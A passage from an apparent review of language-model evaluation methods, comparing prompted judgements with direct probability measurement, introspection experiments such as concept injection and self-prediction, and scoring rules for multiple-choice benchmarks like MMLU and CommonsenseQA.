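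Prompts do not overtake direct measurement at any particular model size. Song and colleagues found a small advantage for prompts at around 70 billion parameters, while Pasternak found a large one in a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion. White and Arase found an advantage in Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 81.7% with yes-or-no questions and 77.9% directly. The number of parameters can also be misleading. One model Pasternak tested has 26 billion but uses only about 4 billion for each token, and it did worse than smaller models in its family, especially with prompts.

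The effect of the material depends mainly on how closely a sentence's probability is related to the property under test. For verb agreement in a widely written language, the two are closely related, and direct measurement works well. For the Ukrainian vocative, probability follows usage, while the test is based on the norm. For scalar inferences, the valid conclusion may be something people are unlikely to say. In the last two cases, a larger model won't necessarily score higher on the direct test, because it may only be better at predicting what people write.

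Instruction tuning is the hardest variable to isolate. It can improve the prompted answers, lower the direct score or do both, and it usually comes with a change in the format of the input. The studies also score prompted answers by different rules, so differences in their prompted scores may reflect the researchers' choices as well as the models' abilities. None of these studies tested grammatical judgements after the model had reasoned in writing, which could also change the prompted scores.

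Running Pasternak's items on the base version of Gemma 4 31B would separate two of the variables. If forced choice still scored much higher than direct measurement, tuning couldn't be the main cause of the gap. If the gap disappeared because the direct score rose, most of forced choice's advantage with ordinary formatting would come from tuning's effect on the sentence probabilities.

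## Whether prompted answers report the model's own probabilities

A prompted answer can be correct without revealing anything about the model that gives it. Someone who has never spoken French can learn from a table of verb endings that "les chats dort" is wrong, but we can't infer from this what they would say in conversation. Language models are also trained on grammar books, so when a model picks "are" over "is" in a prompt, it may be using the same preference that makes "are" more probable when it writes, or something else it has learned about English.

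Song and colleagues tested whether models' prompted answers reflect their own string probabilities. Agreement between the two doesn't show this by itself, because models share many preferences. Most prefer "The keys to the cabinet are" to "The keys to the cabinet is", for example, so model A's prompted answers will also agree with model B's probabilities, even though A isn't reporting on B. If A can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than B's.

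### Why the two models must be similar

Even if A's prompted answers match A's string probabilities better than they match B's, the answers may not report A's probabilities. Suppose A learned from a lot of legal text and B from news. The legal text could affect both A's answers and A's probabilities, making them match better even if neither depended on the other. The more similar A and B are, the less of the advantage shared influences like this can explain.

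Song and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. First, they sorted pairs of models, A and B, into five categories: the same model, versions trained from different random seeds, base and instruction-tuned versions, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. Second, they calculated the correlation across test items between A's and B's direct preferences, which are measured without prompts.

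If model A's prompted answers were just noise, they would match every model's probabilities equally badly. If they contained information about language but involved no introspection, they would match model B's probabilities better the more similar B was to A. Introspection would make A's answers match its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts.

### The design

The 21 open models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and came from the OLMo-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3 and Mistral families. The most closely matched models were from OLMo-2. At both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, that family included three versions trained on the same data in different orders and a final version with averaged weights.

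The grammar experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 from BLiMP and 378 from sentences in *Linguistic Inquiry*. Five of the eight prompts asked about English, for example which sentence was more acceptable, and three asked what the model itself would produce. The introspection analysis used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right can't show which model's probabilities an answer follows.

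The second experiment tested word prediction, with four datasets of 1,000 items. Each item had the beginning of a text and two possible last words:

- The Wikipedia items had an obvious right answer, such as "marriage" instead of "fielder" after a sentence about Van Gogh proposing.
- The news items were similar but came from articles published in late October 2024, after most of the models' training data ended.
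- The nonsense items replaced each word of a news sentence with another word of the same part of speech.
- The random items were strings of unrelated words.

The last two datasets had no right answers, so if a model's prompted answers and probabilities agreed on them, it couldn't be because both were correct.

### Accurate answers that seldom agree on the hard cases

Every model scored above chance on grammar with both methods, and most scored close to 100% on the Wikipedia and news items. On grammar, direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate from 70 billion up. The study's fitted regression puts the two methods at equal accuracy at about 14 billion parameters, so 70 billion isn't a sharp threshold.

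Yet the two methods agreed only weakly. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two methods give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected if they were unrelated. Kappa was about 0.25. Two accurate methods can have a kappa this low if they make mostly different mistakes. Suppose both are right on 90% of pairs. Unrelated methods would then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and a kappa of 0.25 means they agree on 86.5%. Out of 100 pairs, each method gets 10 wrong, but only about three of those errors are shared.

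The correlations between prompted and direct preferences were also low. On the 294 pairs, none exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Removing the easy pairs lowered these figures, as the OLMo results show:

| Items | Correlation with the model's own probabilities | Correlation with other OLMo models' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.363 | 0.362 |
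| Wikipedia | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| News | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| Nonsense | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Random words | 0.188 | 0.180 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. An OLMo model's prompted answers predicted the probabilities of its siblings about as well as its own.

For all 21 models, Song and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted how well model A's prompted answers matched model B's probabilities from the similarity of A and B, with a separate adjustment for each category of pair. Introspection would have made the adjustments for other models negative. Instead, they were close to zero for seed variants and significantly positive, at about 0.05, for models in the same family and for unrelated models. The positive adjustments don't mean that models know others better than themselves, because a model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, and a straight line may predict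 too strong a match at that extreme. But even without the correction for similarity, a model's prompted answers matched its own probabilities significantly better only than they matched those of unrelated models, and the difference was just 0.03.

### How much the null result rules out

Failing to find introspection doesn't prove that there is none, and comparisons between near-identical models are especially likely to miss it. Suppose A's prompted answers do depend on its own probabilities, plus unrelated noise. Then

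$$r(\text{Meta}_A, \text{Direct}_B) = r(\text{Meta}_A, \text{Direct}_A) \times r(\text{Direct}_A, \text{Direct}_B)$$

Suppose A's probabilities have a correlation of 0.95 with B's. If A's answers have a correlation of 0.14 with its own probabilities, their correlation with B's probabilities will be 0.133. The difference is only 0.007, about the size of some differences in the table. In general, the more similar B is to A, the better it works as a control, but the smaller the advantage that introspection could produce.

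Less similar models leave more room for an advantage, so finding no clear advantage over other members of the same family is better evidence against introspection. The evidence is still limited because the correlations were low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might show evidence of introspection.

Only three of the eight prompts asked about the model's own output. People can say that "It is I" is grammatical without claiming they would ever say it, and a model's answer to a question about English likewise need not reflect its own probabilities. The main analysis averaged over all eight prompts, so it could have hidden a small advantage on the three about the model's output.

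The results show that a correct prompted answer is poor evidence about the model's string probabilities. This doesn't mean the answers are guesses, since guesses wouldn't be accurate.

### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reached a more positive conclusion by training models to answer questions about their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it continued "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without first writing out the continuation or any reasoning.

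The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of such questions about itself. They also trained a second model on the same kind of examples about the first. On new sets of tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

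The trained models' answers also contained information about probabilities. If a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict that the second character of its answer will be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On one such task, training Llama to predict its own answers cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it to predict another model's answers cut the gap only to 21.3. The training examples included only the most likely answer to each question, so Llama wasn't directly trained on these frequencies.

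Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. Testing both directions shows that the self-predicting model didn't predict better just because it was more capable. But Llama and GPT-4o differ in training and behavior, so each could predict itself better for that reason alone. A closer control would be a near-identical version of Llama trained on the same examples.

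Even that control might not settle the matter. Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves by self-simulation, where the model internally computes what it would write and then works out the second character. A near-identical model could therefore predict Llama just as well by simulating itself. A tie between the two models would show that Llama's answers contained nothing unique to Llama, but Llama could still be using its own internal computation to produce them.

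Another of their experiments comes closer to separating these possibilities. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, they changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, even though the old and new versions were very similar models.

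The ability was narrow, however. Models couldn't beat a simple baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because a long output is too much to simulate internally. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to pressure from a user, with 74.5% accuracy compared to GPT-4o's 76.5%.

Later studies disagree about whether models have a self-advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own or each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. But the other models came from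 different families, so similarity may again account for some of the advantage.

### Reporting the temperature setting

The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Its example is a model that writes an odd sentence and correctly infers from the oddness that its sampling temperature is high.

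Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a model's report about itself as introspection only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could find out with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer fails this test, because anyone else could read it too. The researchers asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence and judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it.

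This is a good argument against the lightweight definition but a weak test of introspection, because a model could have excellent access to its own probabilities and still fail the test. The sampler applies temperature to the probabilities after the network has computed them, so the network's only evidence of the temperature is the words already chosen.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers can avoid having to find a matching model by changing the state of a single model while keeping the text the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a particular word. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented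 that word's concept. Finally, he added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't succeed by reading what it had already written. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

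A model can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Some injections also made it agree with strange claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

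Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody changed its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from a change to its activations. This undermines the claim that the models specifically recognise changes to their activations. It doesn't show that they had no access to their activations, since a model could notice an unusual state without knowing where it came from.

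Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test of whether models can report conflicts between what they have learned and what a prompt claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3 70B had to predict which of three labels described the strength of its stored answer, and was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier was right 50% of the time using only representations of the words "France" and "Rome" from before the model had processed them in context. The model could therefore have reached its score from the words alone.

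A model can also have information about its state that doesn't reach its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The researchers also decoded each intermediate layer as if it were the last, and found a strong "yes" signal that faded just before the output.

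The wording of the prompt affected what the model reported, but explaining introspection didn't always help. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text worked best, and in Llama-3.3-70B the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted towards "yes" after an injection, in a few conditions by more than answers to the question about injections.

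These experiments are evidence that an internal state can influence a report, but they don't show that models can report the probabilities they assign to strings. An injected concept is a large, artificial disturbance. To report that one sentence is five times as likely as another, a model would need access to a much finer distinction, and it would have to combine the probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence.

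### Learned facts or comprehension

If prompted answers don't report string probabilities, they must reflect something else. Song and colleagues conclude that models' explicit knowledge about language is separate from the knowledge they use to produce it. Pasternak describes two ways to interpret this separation.

On the first view, a model's judgements rest on facts it has learned about language, similar to knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening. String probabilities would then be the better measure of linguistic competence. On the second view, which Pasternak presents as equally plausible, prompts test comprehension and string probabilities test production. He cites West and colleagues' 2024 work on differences between what models can generate and what they can understand. A model might use different knowledge to interpret a sentence than to produce it, and neither measurement would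 then be the single true one.

The Ukrainian results fit the first reading well. Lapa could identify the form that usage guides prescribe even where its string probabilities often favoured another, as we would expect if it had learned the norm as a fact. GPT-4o could imitate the judgements of different kinds of linguist, which also suggests knowledge about standards.

Pasternak's emphasis items fit the second reading better. To decide whether "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" answers a particular question, a model has to interpret the question and work out how the stress changes the sentence. A memorised fact about stress isn't enough for this, but a general rule might be, since a rule also works on sentences the model has never seen.

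Comparing prompting to comprehension and direct measurement to production is simplistic, as Pasternak admits. A model has to process the earlier words of a sentence to assign probabilities to the later ones, so direct measurement also involves comprehension, and prompting involves production because the model has to output an answer. West and colleagues' findings support a difference between the two abilities, but generation was often the stronger one, so the findings give no general reason to expect prompts to reveal more than direct measurement.

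A simpler possibility is that both methods draw on the same knowledge but add different errors. This could produce high accuracy with low agreement, and the weak correlations make it hard to rule out. However, Ide and colleagues found that the two methods have different strengths, which counts against it.

An experiment with an invented grammatical rule could help separate the first two readings. Researchers could train a model on many sentences that follow the rule, with no text that describes it, and teach the model to answer questions about other rules. If the model could then judge whether new sentences follow the invented rule, it couldn't be relying on a description it had read. If it failed even though it assigned higher probabilities to the correct sentences, that would support the view that its other judgements depend on learned facts.

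## Multiple-choice tests scored by probability and by written answer

Most tests of what language models know about the world are multiple-choice exams. A model's score on such an exam depends on how the evaluator turns its output into a choice. Although probabilities revealed more than prompted answers did in most of the grammar tests, they can be the more misleading measure in knowledge tests.

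### The scoring rules

CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, includes a question about what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle.

An evaluator can show the model the question $q$ with the options labelled A to D, add "Answer:", and choose the letter $\ell_i$ with the highest probability as the next token:

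$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i P(\ell_i \mid q, \text{options})$$

The evaluator can also leave the options out of the prompt, attach the text of each one to the question in turn, and compare the probabilities of those texts. This is called cloze scoring. The model never sees the other options, so, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out, their order can't matter. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, list four ways to score the text $a_i$ of an option:

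$$\text{raw} = \ln P(a_i \mid q) \qquad \text{per token} = \frac{\ln P(a_i \mid q)}{\text{tokens in } a_i}$$

$$\text{per character} = \frac{\ln P(a_i \mid q)}{\text{characters in } a_i} \qquad \text{PMI} = \ln \frac{P(a_i \mid q)}{P(a_i \mid u)}$$

The per-token score is MeanLP again, and the per-character score corrects for length similarly. In the last formula, $u$ is a prompt without the question, such as "Answer:" alone. PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more likely the option is with the question than without it.

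Finally, the evaluator can let the model write a reply and extract its choice with a text-matching rule or a second language model.

The table applies the four cloze scores to the CommonsenseQA item. The probabilities and token counts are invented, and the character counts include the space before each option, as OLMES specifies.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | Probability after the question | Probability without it | Raw | Per token | Per character | PMI |
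|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee cup | 2 | 11 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −4.61 | −0.84 | 0.00 |
| whirlpool bath | 3 | 15 | 0.0002 | 0.000004 | −8.52 | −2.84 | −0.57 | 3.91 |
| cup | 1 | 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | −6.21 | −6.21 | −1.55 | 0.69 |
| puddle | 2 | 7 | 0.0040 | 0.0002 | −5.52 | −2.76 | −0.79 | 3.00 |

The puddle ranks first on the raw and per-token scores, while the whirlpool bath ranks first on the per-character score and PMI. If the evaluator listed the options, the same model might give "B" a probability of 0.60 and write "B", or it might give "You" a probability of 0.60 and write "You could use a whirlpool bath". The evaluator would then have to find the choice in the sentence.

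### Competition between wordings

The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, so its low raw score needs explaining. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use this item to show that a model, unlike a person picking from a list, spreads its probability over every possible string, including correct answers that aren't listed. "Bathtub" and "a bathtub" are both good answers and much more common than "whirlpool bath". If they take up most of the probability, little is left for the listed wording, even though the model favors the right concept.

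Their other example is a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

Competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023). In the table, that gap is 0.002 and the unlisted strings have a total probability of about 0.994, so competition could easily decide the result. Now suppose the prompt lists the options, and the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. All other strings then have a total probability of 0.05, which is less than the gap of 0.40, so competition can't affect the choice. However, as the paper's title indicates, moving probability onto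 the listed options doesn't always make the model choose the right one.

Holtzman and colleagues propose a version of PMI as a remedy. They divide the probability of each option by its probability after a short phrase from the task, such as "the answer is:". These are some of their accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model, in percent:

| Test | Raw | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
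| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, the same model scores almost 25 points higher when only the scoring formula changes. But PMI gives the worst score on the last two tests, so it isn't a general solution.

A further experiment supports the diagnosis. It used COPA, a test that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items and measured the probability of the third event after each option. The scored string was then the same for both options, so neither could lose probability to a synonym, and all the scoring rules did well. Minimal pairs work for a similar reason, since the two sentences share most of their wording.

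Gu and colleagues compared the four scores on 15 base models. PMI worked best for every model on OpenBookQA, and the per-character score worked best for every model on HellaSwag. They recommend a fixed scoring rule for each test, using PMI where the options contain unusual phrases. Some gains from a scoring rule are accidental. On a yes-or-no test, dividing by the number of characters slightly helped some models just because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

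### Three scores for MMLU

In 2023, users of a public ranking of open models noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the evaluation software. Three programs all produced something called an MMLU score, but they used different rules:

- The test's original program compared the probabilities of the four letters.
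- HELM, from Stanford, required the right letter to be the most probable of all tokens, not just of the four letters.
- The Harness, which the ranking used, compared the probabilities of each letter followed by the full text of its option.

All three listed the options in the prompt and included five solved examples. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
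|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The ranking put Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, while both other programs put LLaMA well ahead. GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when scoring used only the option letters, but clearly above it when scoring also used the option text.

The scoring rule can't explain every difference. A letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four letters, so on identical prompts HELM's score could never be higher than the original program's. But for Falcon-40B it is 1.3 points higher. Small differences in the prompts, such as an added "Question:", probably account for some of this. The Harness developers later changed their program to match the original.

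### Formats for weak and strong models

Gu and colleagues found a similar split between weak and strong models when they compared lettered options with cloze scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, the eight weakest of their 15 models scored close to chance with lettered options but above chance with cloze scoring. Strong models scored far higher with lettered options. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 93.7% with lettered options and 69.0% with cloze scoring.

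The same change happens as a single model trains. The open model OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score already showed that it was learning the material. After that, its lettered score rose past its cloze score, which levelled off. The lettered format adds a task demand in Hu and Frank's sense, because the model must match each answer to an arbitrary label.

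But cloze scoring also has a drawback that remains as models improve. The model can't compare the options, and an answer such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others. Cloze scoring therefore misses knowledge in Llama-3-70B that the lettered question reveals, even though it is the method closest to direct measurement.

OLMES requires evaluators to run both formats and keep the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo model, follows this rule. The rule prevents a weak model from failing only because it hasn't learned to answer with letters. But two models in the same column of a table may have been tested in different formats. After a model switches formats, some of its apparent progress may also come from getting better at the new format.

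### When the first token and the reply disagree

Instruction-tuned models often write something before their answer, which makes first-token scoring risky. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter at the first position differed from the choice in the written reply. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They trained a classifier to identify the choices in the survey replies.

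On the survey questions, the mismatch rate among the Llama 2 models fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to about half of the questions. First-token scoring always selects the most probable letter, so it records an opinion even when the model's written answer is a refusal. Many mismatches remained even without the refusals.

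Telling the model to start its answer with a single letter lowered the mismatch rate for five of the six models. Showing it a sample question with the answer "C" usually led to more mismatches than this instruction did. With the sample, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with the instruction, but its written answers shifted less and were spread more evenly.

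Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma 7B and compared accuracy on MMLU:

| Instruction-tuned model | Mismatch rate | First-token accuracy | Written accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma scored only slightly above chance when graded by its first-token probabilities, but half of its written answers were correct. Most of its replies began with "Answer:", so the answer letter came after the first token. Llama 2's replies always began with a space token. Reading the letter probabilities at a later position made the results for these models slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

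Comparing accuracy alone understates how often the two methods disagree. Mistral's two scores differ by only 0.4 points, although the methods gave different answers on one question in ten. Some of these differences turned a wrong answer into a right one and others did the reverse, so their effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. The disagreement matters little for ranking models, but it matters a lot for testing whether a model knows a particular fact.

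The researchers also tested how stable each kind of answer was under changes to the question, such as typos, swapped words and reordered options. They measured stability with entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it spreads its answers evenly over four options. When they reordered the options, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 1.04 by first token and 0.68 by written answer, and Gemma had 0.87 and 0.56. With typos, Gemma had 0.60 and 0.40. Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer, was about equally stable either way.

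Some of the position bias that researchers attribute to models therefore comes from first-token scoring. Wang and colleagues also tried PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for particular letters and removes it from the first-token probabilities. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers still showed less bias than the corrected probabilities.

### Written answers as the standard

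The written answer may not always reveal more. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written score was zero. The probabilities of the answer letters might show that it could tell right answers from wrong ones, which the refusals hide. But for someone studying how the chatbot responds to its users, the refusals are the correct result.

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared the written answers of ten base and instruction-tuned models with two probability scores. Both scores were measured after a prompt that listed the options. One used the probability of the option's letter, and the other used the probability of the whole option. They argue that a probability score is unreliable if it agrees poorly with the written answers, because people use these models by reading what they write.

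Agreement between the two methods was usually higher for instruction-tuned models than for their base versions, and varied by test. For the tuned Llama 2 70B, the letter matched the written answer on 93.4% of items in Belebele, a reading test in many languages, but on only 78.1% in TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people are prone to answer falsely. The model scored 55.6% on TruthfulQA when graded by written answer and 35.8% when graded by letter.

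On MMLU, however, nine of the ten models scored higher by the probability of the whole option than by written answer. The tuned Llama 2 70B scored 61.2% by whole option and 55.5% in writing. Written answers can't be the standard here for measuring what a model knows, since this model's written answers miss about 6 points that show up in its probabilities.

Low scores can also come from the prompt. Lyu and colleagues gave no solved examples, and the base version of Mistral 7B scored 38.5% on MMLU by letter probability. Gu and colleagues report 64.0% for Mistral 7B with five solved examples and the lettered format, the better of their two formats. Solved examples show a base model that a letter should come next, so the low score without them is weak evidence against letter probabilities in general.

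Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to a test of how people interpret what others say in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*. They adapted three methods from psychology, in which participants answer freely, choose from a list or rate each option on a scale. The models' predictions changed with the method, both within a single model and across models. This variation is harder to resolve in research on human-like behaviour than in an exam, because there may be no correct answer to show which method worked best.

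### Audits of newer models

The problem persists in newer models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that used the same weights and the same sample of MMLU questions and changed only the scoring. Three setups scored between 75.2% and 77.2%, including one that compared option probabilities after five solved examples. A fourth put the question in the chat format and compared the probabilities of the letters at the first position of the reply. It scored 21.1%, which is below chance, because the evaluator was looking for a letter where the model had no reason to put one. The model still knew the material, and using probabilities was not itself the problem, since another probability-based setup scored 75.8%.

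Another experiment in the same paper shows that written answers have problems too. The evaluators applied three rules for extracting answers to the same set of replies, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports large gaps between the two scores, in both directions, on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test. Gemma 4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by written answer. The choice of scoring method therefore reverses which model ranks first, by a wide margin either way.

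When two scores differ this much, the higher one is usually better evidence of what the model can do, just as passing a grammar test is stronger evidence of ability than failing one is of inability. But the two scores may measure different abilities. If a model reasons before answering, a high written score shows what it can work out, which may be more than it can recall immediately.

Evaluators still disagree about which method to use by default. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a mathematics test, argues for comparing the probabilities of the options because there is no reply to misread, the result doesn't depend on random sampling, and the order of the options has less influence. The last point is true of cloze scoring, but Wang and colleagues found that order had more influence on letter probabilities than on written answers in models whose replies seldom began with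 the letter.

*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) argues for scoring written answers, because a probability score doesn't test what the model writes. In its evaluation, a second model extracts the choice from each reply, with an instruction not to solve the question itself. The paper also reports how often a reply contains exactly one clear answer, which is useful for distinguishing wrong choices from failures to choose.

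Some findings hold under more than one scoring rule. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models favor wrong options that are popular. The researchers mainly used letter probabilities, but they found the same pattern when they scored whole options. This shows that the result doesn't come only from comparing single letters, but it doesn't show what the models would write, because both methods use probabilities.

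### How later training changes the first token

First-token scoring works only if the probabilities at the start of a reply are related to the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, show that this relation can be weak in mathematics. They ranked the 20 most probable first tokens of a reply, forced the model to begin with each one, and let it continue normally. They skipped spaces and any marker that opens the model's reasoning, so the first token was usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To".

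On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 and its 20th most probable about 0.0000003. Yet it solved 96.66% of the problems when it began with the most probable token and 96.63% when it began with the 20th. The base version spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the most probable token to 55.30% with the 20th. So although the tuned model concentrated its probability on one first token much more strongly, starting with that token had almost no bearing on whether it got the answer right.

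The effect is sometimes smaller. Qwen3.6-27B assigned its top answer a probability of 0.974, and its accuracy fell from 96.39% to 90.13% between the first and 20th tokens.

The experiment doesn't directly test multiple-choice scoring, because these tokens are opening words rather than answer letters, but it suggests how first-token scoring can fail. If a model gave 0.995 to "The" after a multiple-choice question, the four letters would share at most 0.005. The evaluator would then rank the options by tiny probabilities that have little effect on what the model writes. The token "A" would be especially hard to interpret, because it could be the first option's label or the start of "A whirlpool bath would be best".

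Kim and No suggest one way that training could strengthen such habits. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes several replies to a problem, and training makes the tokens in the more successful replies more likely. A common method gives every token in a reply the same credit. The most common opening word appears in most of the successful replies, so it gets credit for successes that depended on later tokens. In their experiments, its probability rose steadily during training. However, the comparison between the two versions of Gemma can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

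Instruction tuning can also change the probability a model assigns to text it doesn't write, such as prompts. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions they had tuned in the usual way, to predict responses but not prompts. For Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, the average log probability of the prompts fell after tuning, while that of the responses hardly changed. For Mistral 7B, the average log probability of the responses changed too.

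This may help explain why tuning lowered direct scores on grammar in the studies by Chen and Jumelet and by White and Arase. A sentence that a researcher feeds in is more like a prompt than a response, and tuning doesn't train the model to keep predicting prompts well. But if tuning lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair equally, the comparison would not change, so tuning must also have affected some sentences more than others.

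### Answer probabilities after written reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An evaluator can still measure the probability of the final letter, but that probability now depends on the model's written reasoning as well as the question.

Let $r$ be the reasoning and $a$ the final answer. The overall probability that the model ends up with $a$ is a sum over all the reasoning it might write:

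$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose that a model's reasoning leads to B 60% of the time and to C the other 40%. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the model gives that letter a probability of 0.99 and the other one 0.005. The overall probability of B is then

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.005 = 0.596$$

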